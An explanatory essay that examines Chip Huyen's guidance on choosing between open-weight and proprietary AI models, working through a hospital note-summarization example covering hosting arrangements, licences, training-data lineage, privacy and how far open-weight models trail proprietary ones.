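# Chip Huyen on choosing between open-weight and proprietary AI models

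## The decision and Huyen's procedure for making it

Most companies that build products on large AI models use an existing model instead of training their own. They have to decide whether to pay another firm to run it or run it on machines they control. The choice determines where users' data goes, who can change the model, and much of the running cost.

Chip Huyen, a computer scientist and writer, discusses this decision at length in *AI Engineering* (2025), a book about building and deploying applications on existing models. It was the most read book on its publisher's platform that year. Huyen worked on machine-learning tools at NVIDIA, Snorkel AI and Netflix, taught machine-learning systems at Stanford, and founded Claypot AI, an infrastructure company that Voltron Data bought in January 2024, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Chip Huyen*. Chapter 4 of the book, online as O'Reilly's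 *Evaluate AI Systems*, is about choosing a model. Huyen asks who should run the model midway through the chapter, before discussing benchmarks, because the answer can rule out a large share of the candidates before anyone tests them.

### From a query to an answer

A hypothetical hospital group wants to give its doctors a short summary of each clinical note. Each note is 5,000 tokens long. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that providers bill by. The pilot covers 2,000 notes a day, or 10 million input tokens. At full scale, the group expects 80,000 notes a day, or 400 million tokens, not counting the summaries. Averaged over 24 hours, that is about 278,000 tokens a minute, compared with 7,000 in the pilot. The peak rate would be higher because hospital work isn't spread evenly through the day.

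A doctor opens a note and presses a button to summarize it. The application, which is ordinary software, adds a written instruction to the note and sends both to a model API, the interface through which an application reaches a model. An inference service, made up of machines and software, receives the query through the API and runs the model. The service keeps the model's weights in memory. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, usually billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model. The service uses the weights and the text it received to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the summary is complete. It then returns the summary through the API to the application, which shows it to the doctor.

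The path is the same whoever runs the service. In a July 2024 post on how companies build these systems, Huyen drew the simplest version as an application connected to a single box, "Model API", which represents both outside services such as OpenAI's and models that a company hosts itself. Working systems add document retrieval, filters on inputs and outputs, and a router that sends easy queries to cheaper models. The hospital could write much of this before deciding who will run the model, especially since many providers copy the format of OpenAI's API.

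Self-hosting means running the inference service oneself, even on rented machines. A hospital that leases processors from a cloud company and installs the model on them is self-hosting, but one that sends its notes to a model API run by the same company is not.

### Three arrangements and an awkward fourth

A proprietary model is one whose developer does not release the weights, so the hospital can use it only through an API that the developer licenses. When Huyen wrote, only OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud offered GPT-4 this way.

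An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Huyen calls all such models "open source" for simplicity, though she notes that some people reserve that term for models whose training data is also public. She calls those "open models" and says very few models qualify. Any company can host an open-weight model and sell access to it through an API, as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and many start-ups do. The hospital's second option is therefore to use an open-weight model hosted by one of these suppliers, and to switch suppliers if the service disappoints. Huyen expects these suppliers to try harder on price and quality, since a company with no model of its own can compete only on its API. She also warns that the same model can perform slightly differently from one API to another because each provider speeds it up in its own way, so the hospital would need to test the model again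 if it switched.

The third option is to download the weights and self-host. The notes then stay with the hospital, but the hospital has to do the work of hosting the model. For example, Huyen points out in her 2024 post that a team hosting its own model has less need for filters to stop confidential text from leaking to an outside API, but has to build all the other safeguards that an API provider would have supplied.

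Some commercial providers will also install their service inside a customer's private network, which Huyen treats as equivalent to self-hosting. That makes sense for privacy, since the notes never leave the hospital's network. But if the installed model is proprietary, the vendor's contract still determines what the hospital may do with the weights and for how long, and the hospital cannot move them to another host. It seems better to treat this as a fourth arrangement, which is as private as self-hosting but still leaves the hospital dependent on the vendor.

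### Hard and soft attributes

Huyen's procedure relies on distinguishing hard attributes from soft ones. Hard attributes are those the builder cannot or will not change. Many come from the model's developer, such as the licence, training data and model size, while others come from the builder's own policies on privacy and control. Soft attributes are those the builder can improve, such as accuracy on the task or the tendency to produce toxic text.

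The same property can be soft for one team and hard for another. Latency, the time a user waits, is soft for a team that runs the model, because the team can optimise it to run faster. It is hard for a team that calls a model somebody else hosts. Huyen still held this view in 2026, when she said in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *What’s Left to Build When Software Is Free, with Chip Huyen* that there was not much to be done about inference "if you don't control the model".

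That is a little too strong, judging by her own chapter. The total wait is roughly the time to the first token plus the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens that follow. An API customer can change only the number of tokens. If the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, a 400-token summary takes about 8.5 seconds and a 200-token summary about 4.5, so the hospital can shorten the wait by asking for a shorter summary. Huyen recommends asking for shorter answers and setting conditions that stop the output early. A customer using an open-weight model can also switch to a faster provider. Latency is a hard attribute only when a team has fixed the model, the provider and the length of the answer.

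Her evidence on accuracy is personal experience. In the O'Reilly chapter, she recalls a model whose accuracy stayed near 20% over her first few prompts. The same model, without retraining, reached 70% once she split the task into two steps. She gave up on another model that was still unusable after weeks of adjustment. She does not name the tasks, and two anecdotes don't show how often a model that starts poorly can be improved. They do suggest that a team that tries each candidate with one hurried prompt will reject some that would have worked.

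Huyen also uses "hard" in another sense. Her table of criteria for a fictional application separates hard requirements from ideals. The first token must arrive within 200 milliseconds for 90% of queries, and ideally within 100. The factual-consistency score on the team's own test must exceed 0.8, and ideally 0.9. A hard requirement can apply to a soft attribute, so the hospital might refuse to launch with a factual-consistency score below 0.8 but still keep a model that starts at 0.6. Better prompts may close that gap, but they can't change a licence that forbids the hospital's use.

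### The four steps, and why they repeat

Before looking at any model, Huyen wants the team to write down what the application has to achieve and how it will measure that. Selection then takes four steps:

1. Remove every model with a hard attribute that rules it out.
2. Use public information, such as benchmark scores and leaderboards, to pick the most promising of the rest.
3. Test those on the application's own task and data, weighing quality against speed and cost.
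4. Monitor the chosen model in production, to catch failures and gather feedback.

This order saves work. Reading a licence takes an afternoon, and looking up a benchmark score takes less. The third step takes much more work, because somebody has to decide what a good summary is and mark up enough examples to tell two models apart. Huyen cites a rough guide from OpenAI for the number of examples needed to be 95% confident that one system is better than another, which is about 100 if their scores differ by ten percentage points, 1,000 for three points and 10,000 for one. The hospital's pilot produces 1,000 notes in half a day, but clinicians would have to check the summaries and their time is scarce, so it makes sense to bring them three candidates instead of thirty.

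Public benchmark scores cannot replace this test. Huyen thinks they can weed out bad models but will not identify the best one for a given application, partly because many models' training data included the benchmark questions. Monitoring is still necessary after the private test. When Voiceflow, a software company, and GoDaddy switched to a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Voiceflow saw a 10% drop in performance at classifying what users wanted, while GoDaddy's customer-support chatbot improved. LinkedIn has people check up to 500 conversations with its AI systems every day.

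Huyen calls the steps iterative because a finding at one step can undo an earlier decision. In her example, a team sets out to host an open-weight model, finds in testing that no such model is good enough, and switches to a commercial API. The team had treated self-hosting as a policy, which made it a hard attribute, but dropped the policy when it saw how much quality it would give up. Some attributes that a company lists as hard in step 1 are only strong preferences, and the company finds out in step 3 what it would give up to keep them. A hospital legally barred from sending notes abroad would have to keep that restriction after a bad test result, but it might drop a general preference for keeping things in-house.

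The candidate models also depend on how a team is building its application. A team working only with prompts might start with the strongest model, to learn whether the task is feasible, and then try smaller ones. For finetuning, which means further training an existing model on one's own examples, Huyen suggests debugging the code on a small model and then moving up to the largest one the hardware can hold. Growth in traffic is another reason to revisit the choice, because it affects the price per token differently under the two kinds of hosting.

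On the Super Data Science Podcast in June 2026, Huyen said that a much better model comes out every two to three months, about the length of a development cycle at the companies she talks to, and that she no longer finetunes models. Several new generations could therefore come out between the hospital's pilot and its full launch. The marked-up notes and the scoring rules from step 3 would remain useful after those models were replaced, which is a good argument for spending money on the notes and rules.

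### Seven axes and two questions

For the choice between calling a model API and self-hosting, Huyen compares the options on seven axes:

- **Data privacy:** whether the application's data may go to an outside company.
- **Data lineage:** where the model's training data came from, and on what terms.
- **Performance:** how good a model each option gives access to.
- **Functionality:** what the service offers besides plain text, such as the use of external tools, output in a fixed format, or logprobs (the log probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens).
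- **Cost:** usage fees on one side, machines and engineers' time on the other.
- **Control:** who decides on usage limits, changes to the model and continued access to it.
- **On-device deployment:** whether the model has to run on the user's own phone or computer.

She then sums up the comparison in a table with one column for using model APIs and one for self-hosting. Two columns are too few, because whose weights to use and who runs them are separate questions. Under model APIs, Huyen lists the need to send data to a provider, which results from having the provider host the model, whether its weights are proprietary or open. In the same column she lists the likelihood that the best-performing model will be closed, which doesn't help a customer who calls an open-weight model through an API. That customer must still send data to a provider, but gets the weaker models from the self-hosting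 column.

Setting some of her entries against the three main arrangements shows how they divide.

| | Proprietary model, API | Open-weight model, another firm's API | Open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes to an outside firm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provider sets usage limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access to logprobs | Provider decides | Provider decides | Yes |
| Likely to include the strongest model | Yes | No | No |
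| Builder can keep the same weights | No | Yes, if need be on another host | Yes |

The first three rows depend on the hosting, and the last two depend on the weights. The middle column matches the left column in the first three rows and the right column in the last two, so it would not fit either column of a two-column table.

Huyen knows about the middle arrangement. Early in the chapter she says that API services built on "open source" models have made the decision more nuanced, and in discussing finetuning she mentions that a project's owner can hire a service to finetune an open-weight model. She also notes in the table that model hosting services can reduce the engineering effort of self-hosting, but a team that uses one is, to that extent, no longer self-hosting. The merging does little harm to readers whose only options are a proprietary API and an in-house model. It could lead others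 to conclude wrongly that an open-weight model requires a team to run it, or that a ban on sending data out excludes every proprietary model.

The hospital could make either mistake. If its rules require clinical notes to stay inside its network, it can still choose between an open-weight model it runs itself and a proprietary one a vendor installs there. If the rules allow notes to go to an approved cloud company, it can use that company's API for either kind of model, and the privacy rule gives it no reason to prefer open weights.

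## Ruling models out by licence, training data, privacy and device

The hospital can rule out some models by reading their licences, their developers' statements about training data and the providers' data terms. Any one of these can disqualify a model, however good its summaries are.

### What public training data adds

Huyen uses "open model" to mean one that comes with its training data. With that data, a team can change the model's architecture or training process and retrain it from scratch. The team can also audit the data, for example to check that the developer didn't acquire any of it illegally. The hospital is unlikely to retrain a large model, but its lawyers might want to audit the data.

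Huyen thinks some developers hide this information to avoid public scrutiny and lawsuits. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, from the research group EleutherAI, also cites the threat of litigation as a common explanation. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, points to a legal obstacle that affects even developers willing to share their data. Its *Explaining the concept of data information* argues that the law often permits copying protected works to train a model but not republishing them in a dataset. The organisation's 2024 definition of open-source AI therefore requires less than Huyen's. Developers don't have to release the data, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

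Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition, and none came with the required data recipe. Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition beside this result, but they don't mention training data, so the 2024 definition is the relevant test here.

Open models do exist, despite this result. In its introduction, Mozilla praises Apertus, a Swiss model released with its weights, data and training code. Apertus is near the top of the European Open Source AI Index, along with Olmo 3 from the American institute Ai2 and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. A hospital that insisted on public training data would still have a few models to choose from.

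Some people call open-weight models with restrictive licences "restricted weight". Huyen finds the term ambiguous because she thinks every sensible licence has restrictions, such as a ban on using the model to commit genocide. But standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require users to keep a notice without limiting what they use the software for, and the Open Source Initiative's software definition rules out such limits. The label is still of little use to builders, because it doesn't tell them what the restriction is.

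### Three questions to ask of a licence

Huyen first asks whether the licence allows commercial use. The licence for Meta's original Llama model did not. Such restrictions are now less of a problem among the leading models. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helps build Olmo, listed the licence terms of the main open-weight models in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, and those terms include no outright ban on commercial use.

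Her second question is what restrictions apply to commercial use. Her example is Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose licences she describes as requiring a special agreement with Meta for applications with more than 700 million monthly users. The actual terms are a little different. The limit applies to the combined users of all products of a company and its affiliates, as of the day Meta released the model. A start-up that passed 700 million users later wouldn't trigger the clause, so in practice it affects a few companies that were already very large.

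Newer licences have much lower thresholds, as Lambert's October 2026 list shows.

| Model | Licence | Conditions Lambert lists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GLM-5.2, MiMo | MIT | Keep the notice |
| Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notice |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Separate agreement for inference services above $20 million in revenue; name on the interface above 100 million users or $20 million a month |
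| Muse Spark Open | Custom | Separate agreement for inference services above $20 million; "Built with Muse" label; acceptable-use policy |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; acceptable-use policy |
| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Security review above $10 billion |
| Llama 4 | Custom | "Built with Llama" label; "Llama" in the names of derived models; acceptable-use policy |

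Lambert adds that people have largely not followed the branding rules and that many of these conditions are untested in court. A careful hospital would still follow the conditions.

The Kimi K3 clause affects even customers who never download the model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, notes that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, asked large users of the previous model, K2, only for attribution. For K3, large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the $20 million threshold covers almost every cloud platform that resells models. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3 services, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*, which cited Reuters. Huyen wrote that any API provider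 can support an open-weight model. With K3, most providers need Moonshot's consent first, so customers can be less sure of being able to switch hosts.

Huyen hoped that developers would converge on standard licences, and cited Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma as models released under Apache 2.0. She was wrong about Gemma, because Google's announcement *Gemma 4* (2 April 2026) describes Gemma 4 as the first version under that licence. Earlier versions are covered by Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a custom contract with a list of prohibited uses. It lets Google restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. If Google terminates the agreement for a breach, the user must delete every copy of the model. A team that relied on Huyen's example in 2025 would have accepted these terms without knowing it.

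Her hope has only partly come true. Google moved to a standard licence with Gemma 4, but Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and then added its own conditions to the licence for GLM-5.3 two months later. A builder therefore has to read the licence for the exact version it intends to use.

Huyen's last question is whether developers may use the model's outputs to train other models. This matters for distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger one. The hospital might want to train a small model on good summaries from a large one, because the small model would be cheaper to run. Huyen reports that Mistral at first forbade such training and then allowed it, and that the Llama licences still forbade it when she wrote. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences did forbid it, except for improving Llama models. But Meta dropped the ban with Llama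 3.1 in July 2024, before the book came out, and instead required developers who distribute a model trained on the outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Under the older Gemma terms, Google claims no rights in the model's outputs. But a model trained on those outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a "Model Derivative", and anyone who distributes it must pass on Google's use restrictions. The hospital could train its small summarizer on Gemma 3 outputs, but Google's list of prohibited uses would also apply to the summarizer.

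### Where the training data came from

A permissive licence can't grant rights that the developer never had. In a footnote, Huyen imagines a model X trained on ChatGPT's outputs. X's licence might let people train other models on X's outputs, but if OpenAI's terms forbade training X this way, X "can't be used". This is her main argument for knowing a model's data lineage.

A similar dispute now surrounds several leading open-weight models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms, to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official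 accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. A hospital can't settle the matter because Moonshot hasn't published Kimi K3's training data.

But Huyen's conclusion that X can't be used seems too strong. Terms of service are a contract between a provider and its customer. If Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms, Anthropic has a complaint against Moonshot, but a hospital that downloaded K3 never agreed to those terms. The hospital's risk is less direct, in that a government could ban the model or a cloud company could stop offering it. I would be wary of building a long-lived product on a model in such a dispute, but the accusation alone doesn't make the hospital's use unlawful.

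Copyright claims could reach further because they don't depend on a contract. *Technology and Life Sciences Transactions* (2026), from the American law firm Sidley, discusses a ruling against ROSS, which trained a legal research tool on a publisher's case summaries. ROSS argued that its system learned from the summaries without reproducing them. The federal court in Delaware rejected that defence in part and found infringement, giving weight to the tool's competition with the publisher's own product. The case involved only non-generative AI and the company that trained it, so it doesn't decide whether a hospital may run a language model, but it shows that a developer can lose even if its model never repeats the protected text.

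Huyen's table lists weaker checks on data lineage and copyright as a drawback of self-hosting, and she suggests in another footnote that commercial vendors may be able to certify their models and save customers the work. So far, vendors have been more willing to accept some of the legal risk than to disclose their data. Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models* says that vendors offer indemnities against intellectual-property claims, while open licences provide none. The Gemma terms, for example, disclaim any warranty of non-infringement. Yet OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the training-data summaries that EU law requires, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Even with an indemnity to pay for its defence, the hospital would not know from it whether the model was trained on stolen medical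 records.

A standard licence doesn't tell the hospital much about where the training data came from either. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model under Apache 2.0, and Willison quotes a statement that its developers used publicly available internet content and some datasets obtained from third parties. That description is too vague to audit. The hospital needs one of the few models with public training data if it wants to know what a model learned from, but a proprietary vendor is the better choice if it mainly wants somebody else to bear the legal cost.

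### Who may see the notes

Huyen rules out outside APIs for any company whose policy forbids sending data out. Some countries also forbid certain data from crossing their borders, so a provider handling that data needs servers inside the country. Both are hard limits, but she has weaker evidence that using an API is dangerous where it is allowed.

Huyen starts with Samsung, which banned ChatGPT in May 2023 after employees put company secrets into it earlier that year. They were using the public chat service, which had different terms from the API. In March 2023, OpenAI had announced that it would stop training on API data unless the customer opted in, and that it would keep the data for 30 days by default. The leak shows that staff will paste confidential text into whatever tool is convenient, which is a good reason to give doctors an approved one.

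Her next example is Zoom, which faced a backlash in August 2023 when people noticed new terms allowing it to train AI models on data about how customers used its service. Zoom sells video calls, not a model API, but the case supports her point that a provider can change its policy. A negotiated contract protects the hospital better than a policy on a web page that the provider can edit.

To show why training on customers' data would matter, Huyen cites a finding that StarCoder, a model for writing code, had memorised 8% of its training set. She doesn't explain how the researchers measured this, and the figure would depend on how much of a passage they showed the model and how close a match they required. Even a much smaller share would be serious if the training set contained clinical notes, though a note can leak this way only if the provider trains a model on it.

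Self-hosting doesn't remove that danger if the hospital trains the model on its own notes. Gradient Flow's *The Data Compliance Problem AI Teams Keep Ignoring* warns that finetuned models can memorise examples more readily than large pre-trained ones, partly because their training datasets are smaller and may repeat examples. A summarizer finetuned on one ward's notes could reveal a patient's details to a doctor on another ward.

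Contracts for business use have also improved. Mozilla says proprietary models still lead in compliance, among other areas, because their vendors provide SOC 2 reports (outside audits of security controls), support for HIPAA (the American health-privacy law) and zero data retention (the provider does not keep prompts or answers) by default. The hospital should check that its contract covers all three for the service it plans to use. According to Legaltech News, good confidentiality terms can be harder to negotiate than customers expect, and some standard contracts are unclear.

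Who hosts the model matters as much as the written terms. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting the answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If the accusation is true, those customers' data went to a company they had not chosen. A hospital that ran the same weights on its own machines would avoid this risk because its prompts would not go through those companies' APIs.

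Huyen has found that some companies with strict privacy rules make an exception for models hosted by Google, Amazon or Microsoft. She says their policy is about which services they trust. This makes sense for a hospital that already keeps patient records with one of these providers, because sending a note to a model in the same cloud, under the same contract, exposes the patient to little extra risk.

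The hospital can also remove sensitive details from a query before sending it. In her 2024 post, Huyen describes software that replaces details such as phone numbers with placeholders, then restores them in the answer. She warns that no such method is foolproof. Clinical notes are particularly difficult because a rare diagnosis and a date can identify a patient without a name, and a useful summary may need both.

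### Running the model on the user's device

Huyen gives two reasons to run a model on a phone or laptop. The user may have no reliable internet connection, or may want an assistant that can read private files without sending them anywhere. In either case, she considers third-party APIs "out of the question".

That is true of an API on a remote server, but apps can now also call proprietary models that run on the device. Google supplies Gemini Nano to Android apps through a system service called AICore, and since 2025 Apple has let apps use the language model built into its newer devices. The developer never receives the weights, and the text doesn't have to leave the phone. Huyen's table omits this option and lists on-device use only under self-hosting.

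An app that uses a model supplied by the phone's maker works only on supported devices, and the maker chooses the model and decides when to change it. A developer who wants to choose the model can ship an open-weight one instead. TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License* reports that the smallest Gemma 4 models run completely offline on phones and on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi.

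Most of the strongest models are too large to run on a phone. The download for Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, which would barely fit in the combined memory of twenty processors with 80 gigabytes each. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 62 gigabytes, which fits on one such processor. At half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which is still too much for most phones.

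### The hospital's remaining candidates

Models under MIT or Apache 2.0 pass the licence check. The hospital group wants to summarize notes for its own doctors and doesn't plan to sell the service, so Kimi K3's rule for inference services appears not to apply. The group's lawyers should still check whether the summarizer would have to display the Kimi name. MiniMax M3 is more doubtful because a group that produces 80,000 notes a day almost certainly takes in more than $20 million a year. The group should ask MiniMax for an agreement or drop the model.

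The hospital has to decide how much it wants to know about a model's training data. A rule requiring public training data would leave only open models such as Olmo 3 and Apertus, and would exclude DeepSeek, Qwen and every proprietary model. Few hospitals apply such a rule to other software they buy. It might be more practical to accept undisclosed training data if the vendor offers an indemnity, and to have lawyers review any open-weight model whose developer is in a dispute over how it was trained.

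The privacy rule removes the most candidates. If notes cannot leave the hospital's network, the only options are self-hosting or a vendor's private installation. If notes can go to the cloud company that already stores the hospital's records, the contract has to forbid training on them and require that they stay in the required country. The hospital should get this rule in writing from its privacy officer before anyone compares models, because staff may be repeating an old ban on chatbots that was never meant to cover an approved cloud service.

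Doctors on the wards have a network connection, so the main application doesn't need to run on their devices. A nurse visiting patients in an area without coverage needs a model that runs on the device, and could use a small one on a tablet for those visits while the rest of the hospital uses a larger one.

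## How far open-weight models trail proprietary ones

If the hospital's notes can't leave its network, it can't use most of the strongest proprietary models. How much quality it loses depends on how far open-weight models trail them. Huyen's evidence in the O'Reilly chapter is a chart of scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which shows the gap between the two groups shrinking over time. She thought the strongest open-weight model would probably still lag behind the best proprietary one "for the foreseeable future", but would be good enough for many uses that don't need the strongest model. Many people concluded that an open-weight model would one day match the best proprietary one, and Huyen hoped they were right.

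MMLU is weak evidence of how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. Scores can't rise above 100%, so the leading models' advantage has to shrink as all models approach that limit. The hospital also needs a model that can write good answers, while multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise them.

Huyen gives two reasons for her forecast. A company with the strongest model can earn more by selling access to it than by releasing the weights for others to profit from, so companies tend to release their weaker models and keep the best behind an API. Developers who release a model's weights also learn little about how people use it, so they get less of the user feedback that commercial developers can use to improve their models.

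In a footnote, Huyen asks why anyone would spend millions or billions of dollars on a model and then give it away. Meta may have wanted to keep Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in check. Mistral and Cohere released some models while running their own APIs, but she points out that other companies hosting those models would eventually compete with Mistral and Cohere. The remaining argument is that openness is better for society, and she hoped there would be enough goodwill for it to prevail.

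### Counting a lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first proprietary model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Raschka chose this index because it puts old and new models on a common scale.

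Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary models with 368, which was 31 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The 64 days measure how quickly Moonshot caught up with an earlier model, but the 93 days matter more to a builder choosing a model on 3 December. The 31 points measure the leader's advantage only on this index. Mozilla reported a three-point gap in September on a different Artificial Analysis index, so the two figures don't show that the gap grew tenfold.

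All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that some companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That matters for judging who leads in research, but a hospital can't use an unreleased model.

### Three months, four months or eight

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed proprietary ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

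In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and 8 points for the year so far, with 8 points being about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The longer lag doesn't show that the gap widened, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method. In October it averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each score level. In May it averaged the lag over days, which also counts the time that passes before a better open-weight model replaces the leading one.

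Epoch used a lenient test for whether an open-weight model had caught up with a proprietary one. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Epoch also warns that its figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see.

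American government testers found longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did better, and CAISI rated its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

The lag also depends on the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyberattack tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the long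 attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that the proprietary models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3 didn't match them at first, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest leading models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The tests differ, but they give little sign that the narrowing of the gap that AISI saw in July had continued.

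Raschka's comparison goes back to 2024, far enough to check for a longer trend.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag has not narrowed steadily across these releases. When Ergo came out, it was the best American open-weight model but not the best overall, and by 3 December it was 177 days behind. Even without Ergo, the lag rises before it falls, and it ends only a week shorter than in 2024. Huyen's forecast has held so far, although a lag of two or three months is probably smaller than many of her readers would have guessed.

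A hospital with modest hardware faces a larger gap, because the best open-weight models are very big. Mozilla found that the best model a single server could run scored ten points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best model a single graphics processor could run scored 23 points below.

### Who releases their best models

Huyen's argument about incentives fits what the leading companies have done. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The open-weight model scores 141 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2025, Mistral offered Medium 3 only through an API, when the model scored about six points higher than Mistral Large 2, whose weights were public. Meta offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026 and later released a version called Muse Spark Open.

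Moonshot launched Kimi K3, its leading model, on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. According to *GLM-5.3* in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, first offered GLM-5.3 to subscribers of its coding service, with the API to follow and the weights due two weeks after launch. Interconnects estimates that Zhipu takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the weights Zhipu publishes are close to those of its best model.

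Companies may release open weights partly out of goodwill. Moonshot said it wanted to speed up the spread of advanced AI and promote research, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. But companies also have commercial reasons. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports the argument that a company without enough hardware to serve everyone can still gain influence if others run its model. Zhipu reportedly reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, helped by a strong business installing models on customers' premises. Its share price also depends partly on benchmark scores, so a strong release can benefit the company even if nobody buys access.

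Amazon's motive is less clear, as is whether Ergo is its best model. But Amazon rents out computing power, so even without charging for the model, it can earn money from customers who run Ergo on its cloud.

Huyen asked what a company with the strongest model would do. Moonshot and Zhipu don't have the strongest model, and they may gain more from wide use of their models than from keeping them proprietary when customers can get better ones elsewhere. Her argument therefore explains why the leading model is likely to be proprietary, but it doesn't imply that open-weight models are far behind. A follower that took the lead would have a new reason to stop releasing its best models. Moonshot has already taken a step in that direction by asking large hosting companies for a share of their K3 revenue, which also addresses Huyen's worry about hosts competing with the developer.

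Her point about feedback applies more to released copies of a model than to its developer. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes how Moonshot offers K3 through its website, mobile apps and a coding tool. Moonshot can learn from how people use these services, but it doesn't automatically learn anything from a hospital running K3 privately or from another host's customers. The use of open-weight models outside their developers' own services is considerable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Moonshot and Zhipu therefore get some feedback, but less than they would if every user had to go through their own services.

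### Will the gap close?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the most detailed case that the gap will shrink. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era, they chose benchmarks that were demanding at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading proprietary model. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

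The halving depends on which model starts the era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by about 30% from the previous era. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend.

The eras help explain why Raschka's figures rise and fall. Llama 3.1 405B came out late in the first era, when OpenAI was improving GPT-4's price and speed more than its intelligence. By Epoch's rating, Llama matched the best proprietary model for a few weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini and the gap reopened.

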